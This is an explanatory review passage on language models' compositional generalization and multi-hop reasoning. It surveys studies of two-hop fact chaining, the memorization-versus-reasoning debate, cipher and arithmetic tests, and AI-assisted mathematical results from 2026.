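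The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating every word as a single circle. This similarity is less impressive because the researchers had put such mistakes into its training data at about the human rate.

This kind of practice cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" problem from 99.27% to 0.22%. On the COGS tests of new words in known structures, it cut the error rate from 6.08% to 0.87%. The 6.08% came from a transformer trained without this practice, so by 2023 ordinary training could already handle most of these COGS cases.

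But the network got every one of SCAN's longer commands wrong, as well as every COGS sentence with a new structure. The practice tasks for these two benchmarks had only swapped the meanings of words, so the network had no practice with new structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks. Their results show that a standard network can be systematic, which critics had doubted, but that this skill doesn't automatically extend to kinds of novelty the network hasn't practiced.

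### Does pretraining remove the novelty?

A large language model has almost certainly been trained on many sentences like "The cake on the table burned", so its success on COGS is no longer evidence that it can handle a new structure. Moisio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jabbar and colleagues in which pretrained models had no trouble with such sentences.

Pretrained models also do better on these tests when the words are familiar. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced words in the tests with words that were absent from the pretraining data. The scores of pretrained models dropped sharply, while those of networks trained from scratch did not. Some of the drop may have occurred simply because a pretrained model has had no chance to form a useful representation of a word it has never processed.

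However, pretraining does more than expose a model to the answers. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that pretraining only on other human languages, or only on computer code, also improved results on SCAN and COGS, although both tests are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse. A model pretrained without English sentences can't have stored the test combinations, so it must have learned something more general about how sequences fit together.

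### Deeper nesting

One way to give a pretrained model unfamiliar material is to nest clauses more deeply than people normally do. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026), natural language rarely goes beyond five levels of nesting, and people struggle with three when each clause sits in the middle of another.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, used sentences of this kind, such as "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed." Half of their sentences were plausible, and half described unlikely events, such as a mailman seating a waiter. A model that follows the grammar should do equally well on both. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the easiest questions, which ask who did what:

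| Levels of nesting | Written reasoning | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| 1 | Yes | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 6 | No | 80.9% | 43.0% |
| 6 | Yes | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, Claude seems to have taken a shortcut when the grammar became complicated, relying on what usually happens in the world. With reasoning, it could work out the structure even when the meaning didn't help. Reasoning also raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, but they gained more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, so reasoning did not reduce their dependence on meaning as it did Claude's.

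On the hardest questions, which ask about causes and consequences, Claude scored only about 60% at six levels, even with reasoning. Madhusudan and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental limit. The questions themselves may explain part of the low score, since Claude without reasoning got only about half of them right at a single level. A small trial with people is inconclusive because only three people read each sentence, and their accuracy on plausible sentences fell to 39% at three levels but rose to 72% at four.

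More computation also helps networks trained from scratch. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly learned to evaluate true-or-false expressions with up to eight levels of nesting. With enough repetitions, it stayed above 90% accuracy on expressions with up to 14 levels of nesting.

### Two school problems in a row

Language models can also fail to combine skills they know when each one is easy. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) links pairs of school mathematics problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. In one pair, a third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands and two thirds of those are female, so 6 female unicorns live there. In the second problem, 6 is the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches. His locker is a quarter the size of Zack's,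 which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

A model that solves 90% of the first problems and 90% of the second ones when they appear separately should solve about 81% of the pairs, the product of the two rates. Most models solved fewer pairs than the product of their own rates predicted. The shortfall was 2 to 12 times as large in cheaper models as in more expensive ones from the same family, even when their scores on single problems were similar. A small Qwen model specialized in mathematics solved over 80% of a set of high-school competition problems but less than 60% of the pairs.

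Hosseini and colleagues found little sign that the models had memorized the original problems, since changing the numbers barely affected most scores. Instead, models overlooked details when a second problem was present, or solved the first problem and then made a mistake in the second. Putting an unrelated problem first did little harm, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the mistakes.

Fine-tuning gave the critics some support. As the researchers trained a Gemma 2 model on school problems, its scores on single problems kept rising, but its scores on pairs of problems began to fall after 100 training steps. The model was apparently learning to fit the format of the test. The study did not include any of the later models trained to reason at length.

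*Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) reports that gaps of this kind narrow in larger models but persist even in leading ones. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found that several open models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, could solve the separate steps but not the whole problem in 33% to 48% of its groups of mathematics problems, depending on the model. They failed even with a plan that included the answers to those steps, so the hard part may be something the chosen steps left out. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) points out that the number of steps in a problem depends on how finely one divides it, so part of the measured gap may come from how the problems were divided rather than from an inability to combine steps.

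## Can language models chain two facts without writing down the step between them?

The paired school problems let a model write out its working, but a stricter test of composition asks for the answer immediately. "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" is a two-hop question because a model has to look up who performed *Imagine*, John Lennon, and then look up his wife, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the middle item that appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model that must start its answer immediately has to find both facts in a single forward pass.

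In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues defined the compositionality gap as the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both facts. A model that knows both facts behind 80 questions but answers only 20 correctly has a gap of 75%. Leaving out questions with unknown facts separates a failure to combine facts from ignorance of them.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) report in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that early measurements found a considerable gap in many models between knowing two facts and chaining them, and that this gap did not shrink as models grew. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, saw signs that it was narrowing in larger models. They also pointed out that a model can answer two-fact questions correctly by remembering the answers.

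### How a shortcut can imitate reasoning

A prompt might ask where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and end with "the country of". Johansson was born in 1984 and the 1984 Games took place in Los Angeles, so the right answer is the United States. But a model could give this answer without working out the year. Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" appear together on many pages, and the model may have linked the two. It could also ignore her name and complete "the country of" with the country that most often follows those words. Either shortcut would fail for an American born in 1980, when the Games were in Moscow.

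Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that blocks both routes. Most companies don't release their training data, so the researchers searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections and kept only the 7,232 questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. They then gave each model a second version of each question with the key information removed, such as one with "the person" in place of Johansson's name. They did not count a question if the model answered both versions correctly. They also did not count answers that listed several candidates or mentioned the bridge entity.

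They tested 41 models and counted only questions for which a model knew both facts. The two best models scored as follows:

| Questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Bridge entity is a country | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 5.7% | 6.7% |

The overall scores are weak evidence about composition in general, because the intermediate answer is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions. A typical one asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. The intermediate answer is a country in only 166 questions, and most of those ask for the national anthem or numeric code of the country where a university is located. The high scores on the country questions therefore come from a small, narrow set, but with the shortcuts blocked they are hard to explain without some composition.

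Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better when the bridge entity is a country because training texts more often present facts about a country together or already combined. They also found that a small Mistral model formed an internal representation of the bridge entity less often when that entity was a year. Some of the failures on years may therefore occur when the model retrieves the first fact, before it can combine the two.

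Without these precautions, scores on the same kinds of question were about three times as high. Yang and colleagues also checked the questions that Press and colleagues had used. For 85% of them, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a large public collection. A shortcut was therefore available for those questions, but this check doesn't show whether any model used it.

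The most direct evidence of real composition in this study came from OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers published its training data in the order it was used. On 110 questions, OLMo knew both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the two facts first. No training passage contained both the subject and the answer. The result rests on very few questions, but it shows that ordinary training can produce some ability to chain facts.

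### Finding the second fact too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied where in a network the two look-ups happen. They ran two-hop questions through six Llama and Pythia models and recorded the internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the performer of Imagine". They inserted that state into a different prompt, which led the model to describe what it represented. If the model wrote about John Lennon, it had identified him by the end of the phrase.

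The bridge entity appeared in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its final answer was right. In the 40-layer version of Llama 2, it first appeared around layer 8 on average, while the answer appeared at the end of the question around layer 17. In this model, the bridge entity appeared in 48% of cases where the final answer was wrong and 49% of cases where it was right. So the model often identified Lennon but failed to name his wife, even though it could name her when asked directly.

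A possible reason is that information moves through the layers in a fixed order and each layer has its own weights. If the layers that hold the fact about Lennon's wife come before the layer where the model identifies Lennon, the model cannot go back to use them.

To test this, Biran and colleagues took the internal state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one, and let the model continue from there. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, this produced the right answer with at least one pair of layers. This shows that the model often had the knowledge but couldn't access it. The figure doesn't mean that developers could fix two thirds of the errors this way, because success with any pair counted, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs.

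To examine how models learn to chain two facts, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. Every fact appeared on its own, and 95% of them were also used in two-hop examples. In one run, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it got at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions right. With about 50 times as much training, it became almost perfect on new questions about the 95%. Dziri and colleagues had looked for this delayed improvement, called grokking, in GPT-3 without success. On two-hop questions about the 5% of facts that had appeared only on their own, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

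The trained network used its lower layers to find the bridge entity and its upper layers to look up the second fact. The upper layers therefore needed their own copy of every fact they might have to supply. Two copies of 40,000 facts make at most 80,000 items. Memorizing the training data would mean storing 313,600 items, made up of the 40,000 facts and 7.2 two-hop examples for each of the 38,000 facts in the larger group. Training tends to eventually favor the solution that requires less storage, which would explain the slow change from memorized answers to a working procedure. But training doesn't reward the network for copying a fact into the upper layers if no example uses it there.

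The same network design did not have this problem when comparing two entities, even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison. A comparison allows the network to look up both facts at the same time, so one copy of each fact is probably enough.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the roles of the two facts. They also trained a looped version of the network, which runs its input through the same four layers twice so that both look-ups use the same weights.

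| First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect | 100% |
| No | Yes | Partial success | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The standard network's success depends on whether it has practiced using the second fact as the second step of a two-hop question. When it learns a fact on its own, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on, so the upper layers never have to look up anything about an entity that an earlier layer has identified. Looping also helped on questions made from real facts, though less. When neither fact had been part of two-hop training, two looped networks got 62% and 66% right.

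These networks had learned a procedure that worked on new combinations of facts, but only when the facts were stored where the procedure could use them, which is a narrower failure than being unable to learn rules.

### Combining facts a model has just learned

If a test uses facts from the web, the model's training data may already combine them. Balesni and colleagues avoided this by inventing the facts. They wrote 693 trios, such as Russ, his spouse Hay, and Hay's birthplace, a town called Showing. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and small Llama and Qwen models on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 trios, the training also included the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn the task. They kept the other 243 trios for testing.

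The models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the step between them. When they had to name the city immediately, their accuracy was at chance. The researchers could also check the probabilities for two of the models, and the right city was no more likely than a random one from the test.

If the order of the layers were the only obstacle, the models should have done much better. With facts stored in random layers, the first fact should come before the second about half the time, giving about 50% accuracy. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into its early layers and the second facts into later ones, but this did not help. They also tried an extra training objective that rewarded the model for representing Hay internally, but the model learned to do this only for its training questions, not for new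 ones.

Balesni and colleagues suspect a cause much like the one Boshi Wang and Huan Sun proposed for the reversal curse. The model learns to produce the bridge entity, "Hay", as an answer but needs it as an input to find the birthplace, and its internal forms of "Hay" in these two roles may not match.

When the researchers put both facts in the same training document, Llama did answer some questions correctly without writing down the step between them. But if Russ and Showing appear in one document, the model can learn to link the two names directly, so this is weak evidence of composition.

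Combining a newly taught fact with one the model already knew gave much better evidence of chaining. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favorite programming language. They then asked about the language's creator without naming Scala, which the model could know only from its original training. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly, well above chance. It knew only about 65% of the facts it needed from its original training, so it succeeded on roughly three in ten of the questions it had the knowledge to answer. No document connects Nadia with the creator of Scala, which rules out both a shortcut and a remembered answer.

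The researchers were surprised that one familiar fact made such a difference and left the reason open, but the work on small networks suggests one. The web mentions Scala's creator in many kinds of sentence, including some that describe the language without naming it, so the later layers may have their own copy of the fact. They may not have a copy of a fact about Hay that the model has seen only in 30 similar wordings. In all 17 sets the new fact came first and the familiar one second. If this explanation is right, the opposite order should be much harder.

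### How much practice does it take?

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how many more training examples a model needs as the chain gets longer. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on facts about 500 invented people connected by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". A three-hop question might be "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer's teacher?" The models had to answer without writing any intermediate steps.

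| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest training set that worked | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% |

Each extra hop required about ten times as many examples. With half the required number, accuracy was only 4.9% on three hops (100,000 examples) and 6.3% on four hops (a million). Yao and colleagues call this growth exponential, although they tested only three chain lengths and a few training set sizes. They traced it to the number of ways to combine relations. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, 20,000 examples were enough for four-hop questions too.

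These results don't fit the idea that the model only looks up stored answers. The successful four-hop model had trained on one eighth of the possible questions and answered essentially all of the 3,000 new test questions correctly. The researchers found the intermediate people represented one after another in its successive layers. They also proved a result suggesting that a transformer using this method needs more layers as the number of hops grows. Training on shorter chains first reduced the number of examples needed, but that number still grew with the number of hops.

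Ordinary text contains nowhere near 2 million four-hop questions about the same few hundred people, so long chains could remain difficult for a model that has learned to answer two-hop questions well.

A network can learn to chain facts that were never part of a two-hop training example if it also sees every fact in a second layout. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, showed this by repeating Wang and colleagues' experiment on a smaller scale. The second layout began with a placeholder, which moved the fact to the position it would have as the second half of a two-hop question. With this added data, accuracy on two-hop questions about those facts rose from near zero to 100%.

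This worked only when the facts that did appear in two-hop examples also had the new layout. Without two-hop examples, the network didn't learn to compose facts. The identity bridge, which had helped with reversed facts, also failed here. It had worked on a simpler two-hop task, but its developers believed it had created a direct link from the subject to the answer, not a chain of two look-ups. The new layout depends on a rigid artificial format, so it isn't ready to use for training on ordinary text. But with it, a standard transformer can overcome this failure without a change to its design.

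Accuracy also depends on which tokens a network is trained to predict. Wang and colleagues trained theirs to predict only the final entity, while a language model learns to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared the two methods using small looped networks that pass the bridge entity to the second loop in the same form as an input word. The test questions used bridge entities that had never served as a bridge in training. In the most reliable design, networks trained to predict only the answer averaged 99% accuracy at the end of training. When networks of that design were trained to predict every token, accuracy peaked at an average of 78% and then fell to 49%.

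During the decline, the network still recalled both facts and usually found the bridge entity, but it could no longer carry out the second look-up. Zhang and Chen could not fully explain why. Their networks saw only one type of sentence, so it is unclear whether large models have the same problem. Still, experiments that train only on answers may make composition look easier to learn than it is in ordinary training.

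In Zhang and Chen's study, an ordinary looped network never got more than 1.2% of these questions right, while the looped networks of Zhang, Wang and colleagues did well. Much of the difference is probably due to the number of two-hop training examples. In the part of their world that had such examples, Zhang and Chen provided two per fact, compared with 7.2 in the other study.

Language models can struggle to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. In a later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, Allen-Zhu tested models of up to 8 billion weights trained on at least a trillion tokens of web text. The prompt gave birth years for three people. For three more, it named only someone from the first group who shared their birth year, and the model had to work out the year for one of them. Almost every model scored within 5 percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-weight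 transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences. The same models were almost perfect at repeating a birth year stated directly in the prompt.

These models were trained only to predict web text, and much more capable models exist. Claude Opus 4.5 answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop ones, when its prompt included a table of the relevant facts for each step and repeated the tables and the question. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples early in training. This and the other experiments suggest that a lack of practice is a main cause of the failures.

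### What newer models can do at once

Newer commercial models are much better at combining facts they have stored. One test used questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" The models had to give only the answer.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. Progress was also uneven, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring lower than the older Opus 4.

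The scores for Claude and Gemini come from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it responds. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%.

The questions combined facts that rarely occur together, and always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. Most chains passed through a number, such as an age or an atomic number. GPT-4o had done very badly with years, which are also numbers, in the test by Yang and colleagues. The two tests' scores aren't directly comparable, because the newer test counted every question, even if a model didn't know the facts. Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the separate facts when checked, but an older model such as GPT-4 may have known fewer.

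The newer test has other weaknesses. Its questions come from a small number of templates, and nobody searched training data for documents that mention both the subject and the answer. Gemini 3 Pro also has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so the test used a workaround to make it answer immediately and marked a response wrong if it included any reasoning. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it, which would inflate its scores. Its near-chance results on four-hop questions are evidence against this, since written reasoning would have made those questions easy.

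### Leo Gao's predictions

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. He turned this into two questions on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. The easier one was whether, by 2026, a model could add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The harder one was whether a model could name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

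Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered the easier question correctly in all 128 attempts. On the harder one, Gemini succeeded 80% of the time with the added numbers and 20% without them, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. Gao's prediction was therefore wrong for the easier question. The outcome for the harder one depends on what counts as a fair attempt, because Gemini also had 20 solved examples in its prompt, and the original bet probably didn't allow for those. One of the two markets was still open in September 2026, and bettors gave "yes" a 68% chance.

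The two questions test different abilities. Uranium's atomic number and Euler's age don't depend on each other, so a model can look them up in parallel and add them. Naming the element requires another look-up that can't begin until the model has the sum. On larger sets of similar questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right when the answer was a sum and 36% when it had to turn the sum into an element. Opus 4.5 got 86% and 7%. These results are consistent with what the work on layers suggests, that the main difficulty is using one result to find the next.

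### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

A September 2026 comparison of GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol suggests another large improvement. Each model answered 24 hand-written prompts at least 20 times each. Four of the prompts build on one another. In the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The next describes Belgrade as the national capital farthest down the Danube instead of naming it. The other two also describe the Danube instead of naming it, first as the longest river through Ulm and then as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace.

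| Starting point | Steps needed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Its accuracy dropped as the chain got longer, but it still completed four or five steps fairly often, which no model had done in the earlier test.

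Twenty-four prompts are too few for a reliable estimate, and repeating a prompt shows only how consistently a model answers it. The comparison included no other models. OpenAI's software reported that Astra used no reasoning tokens. The prompts were newly written, so Astra is unlikely to have remembered the answers, but it may have skipped some of the steps. For example, Ulm and the Danube are so closely associated that replacing one with the other may add little difficulty, which would fit the small drop from 70% to 62%.

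One hypothesis is that Astra does better because of a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers more than once. A fact stored in an early layer would then be available again after the model had found the bridge entity. The experiments on small looped networks make this plausible but don't show that it is true of Astra, which also differs from Sol in other ways. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to looping. A proper test would compare a looped and an unlooped model with the same training.

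### Writing the step down

When models can write out the bridge entity, most of the difficulty disappears. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o's score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and it no longer mattered much whether the bridge was a country or a year. Models almost never got a question right immediately but wrong with written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the newer questions correctly when it could reason first, and it scored above 95% at every chain length up to four hops. Without reasoning, it got fewer than a third of the two-hop questions right.

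The mechanism described above explains why writing down the intermediate step helps so much. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the next forward pass at the first layer. Every layer can then be used to find his wife, so the model needs only one copy of that fact. The name is also in the form the model usually receives as input, which removes the mismatch between the two roles of the bridge entity. Each further hop requires only a few more words.

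## Do these failures show memorization, and do they limit what language models can do?

The reversal curse, long multiplication and two-hop questions matter outside the laboratory because they support an argument about where AI is heading:

1. The failures show that language models memorize instead of learning rules.
2. A system that memorizes can't cope with anything really new.
3. An AI would have to cope with new things to be seriously dangerous.
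4. Scaling up language models will therefore not produce dangerous AI any time soon.

It is hard to find anyone who defends the whole argument, but Gary Marcus has long defended the first half, that these failures show memorization. Writing about the reversal curse, he called neural networks "pointillistic masses of blurry memory", whose answers depend on the exact question and on what happened to be in the training data. He repeated his argument that systems without explicit variables fail outside the space their training examples cover, and that no set of examples covers everything in real life.

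Marcus also argued by counterexample. The claim that all odd numbers are prime holds for 3, 5 and 7, but 9 refutes it. He treated a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother, but can't name her son when given her name, as a similar counterexample. He asked how anyone could think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, was close.

In *Math is hard*, Marcus drew the same conclusion from arithmetic. He discussed MathGLM, a model with 2 billion weights trained on 50 million arithmetic problems. It got 85% of five-digit multiplication problems right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Marcus inferred that the model generalizes by similarity to its training examples and never learns the algorithm. He made the same observation about o1 in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*.

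A drop in accuracy on longer problems is weak evidence of memorization, because small errors in carrying out a sound procedure also add up as problems get longer. Transformers that added 100-digit numbers after training on at most 20 digits are a counterexample to the claim that these networks can never learn an algorithm from examples.

Marcus does not argue that these limits make AI safe. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (September 2026), he accused the leading companies of knowingly doing something irreversible and "incredibly dangerous". He doesn't worry much about human extinction, but mainly because people are resilient and live all over the world. He also wrote, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), that nobody had explained convincingly how a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. So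 the claim that danger requires novelty must come from people who use his criticisms as reassurance.

### Common tasks and rare ones

Comparing performance on two equally difficult tasks, one more common in the training data than the other, is a better test of memorization than failure alone. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. One of their tasks was decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web. A shift of 1 is the obvious example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

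| Common task | GPT-4 | Rare task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

The calculation in the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it are common on the web. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order at similar rates, so sorting numbers served as a control for the sorting task. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

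Someone who can shift letters along the alphabet by 1 and by 3 can also shift them by 2. GPT-4 scored below 3% on all 22 of the less common shifts, which suggests that it had learned a separate table of 26 letters for each popular shift. This is stronger evidence of memorization than most of the failures critics cite, because a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3. In other tests, the rarer problems are also harder. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025), for example, makes problems rarer partly by adding digits and lengthening lists, which would also cause errors in a system that followed the right procedure.

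McCoy and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. When the letters were shifted by 13 places, it decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences but only 13% of those that were jumbled words. Its mistakes were often fluent. For example, it decoded a sentence about something not planned from the beginning as one about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

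They explain this with Bayes' rule, which says that the best guess at an output is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output).

The left-hand factor measures how well a candidate sentence fits the encoded letters, and the other measures how common the sentence is. If the correct sentence fits the letters 10 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as common, the wrong one comes out 10 times as probable. For a perfect decoder, every wrong sentence has a fit of zero, so how common it is makes no difference.

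A preference for likely answers therefore shows that a model is unsure of its decoding, not that it has no way to decode. People reading bad handwriting also favor words that make sense. McCoy and colleagues argued only that rare tasks and answers are harder for language models. They used simple prompts, although they knew that asking models to write out their steps could raise the scores.

### What reasoning training changed

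A year later, the same group tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. GPT-4 had scored 3% on second-letter acronyms, and o1-preview scored 99.9%.

Scores near 100% can hide differences, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was again much better at putting the words in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. It also decoded ciphers that shift letters by 13 places better than those that shift them by 12, except when the answers were very likely sentences. Its accuracy on ciphers still depended on how likely the answer was, rising from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

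o1 wrote far more reasoning on the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than on the common versions, with almost the same accuracy. A system would need that extra reasoning to work through an unfamiliar procedure, but would gain little from it if it could only recall familiar answers. However, OpenAI hasn't disclosed o1's training data, which may have included similar puzzles.

Memorization and reasoning can also occur in the same answer. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), a study of shift ciphers, concluded that written reasoning reflects both memorization and a noisy form of genuine reasoning. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that automatically written instructions helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they included how to continue from one end of the alphabet to the other. If so, some of the errors came from mishandling that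 step. No one seems to have published a repeat of these tests with the leading models of late 2026.

### New numbers in old problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, looked for memorization in school mathematics. They turned 100 problems from a popular test into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Models generally did worse on the new versions, and adding an irrelevant remark lowered their scores much more. In a problem about counting kiwis, for example, models subtracted five kiwis after reading that five were smaller than average. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

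*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports a rerun with 15 small open models, in which the new numbers had a smaller effect. The average drop was 5.4 percentage points, compared with 7.7 in the original study. All 15 models still did worse on the new versions in the rerun, but Gemma 7B's drop, the largest in the original study, shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3. In the original study, Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version had exactly the same score on the new problems, so one of those scores may have been a mistake.

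A model that had simply stored the answers to the 100 familiar problems would have done much worse when the numbers changed. Even a 5-point drop may not come from memorization, because some of the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder. The mistakes caused by irrelevant remarks are better evidence for the critics, since a model that subtracts the small kiwis seems to be following a rule of thumb that every number in a problem must be used. But following a rule of thumb is different from recalling a stored answer, and pupils who have done many similar exercises make the same mistake.

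Scores on harder versions, which add clauses to each problem, depend heavily on the prompt. *From Reasoning to Code* (2025) tested a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on the hardest set. Before any extra training, the model scored 29.8% with no worked example and 58.8% with one, though a single example could not plausibly have taught it logic.

### Which documents matter for an answer

If a model retrieves stored answers, the training documents that most influence its response to a question should contain the answer, whereas if it has learned a procedure, they should demonstrate that procedure. Laura Ruis and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using the kind of influence estimate that Grosse and colleagues had applied to the example about the first President of Astrobia. They examined two models, with 7 and 35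 billion weights, and 2.5 billion tokens of their training text.

For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a mostly different set of documents. For simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type. These documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results, but many showed how to do the calculation, with a formula or in code.

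The study by Ruis and colleagues is some of the best evidence that models learn procedures from examples. The researchers searched only part of the training data, so answers to the mathematics problems could have been in the rest, but that part contained answers to many of the factual questions. The mathematics was easy, though, and applying a method that appears in many documents is only modestly novel. A harder test is needed to settle whether a memorizing system can produce anything really new.

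### Results nobody had written down

AI systems passed such a test in 2026, when they solved problems that had no known solution. One concerned 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed by any method would grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. AI refuted it in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, one of the company's internal Claude models found the core algorithm with no human input.

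Many published results assumed that the hypothesis was true, so relying on memory would have led the model toward the wrong answer. In McCoy and colleagues' terms, the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text.

Other results came from people working with AI. In November 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described heavily AI-assisted proofs that two standard sets of equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds without any outside force. The same month, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function connected to the prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported it under the sarcastic title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which uses a dismissive name for language models.

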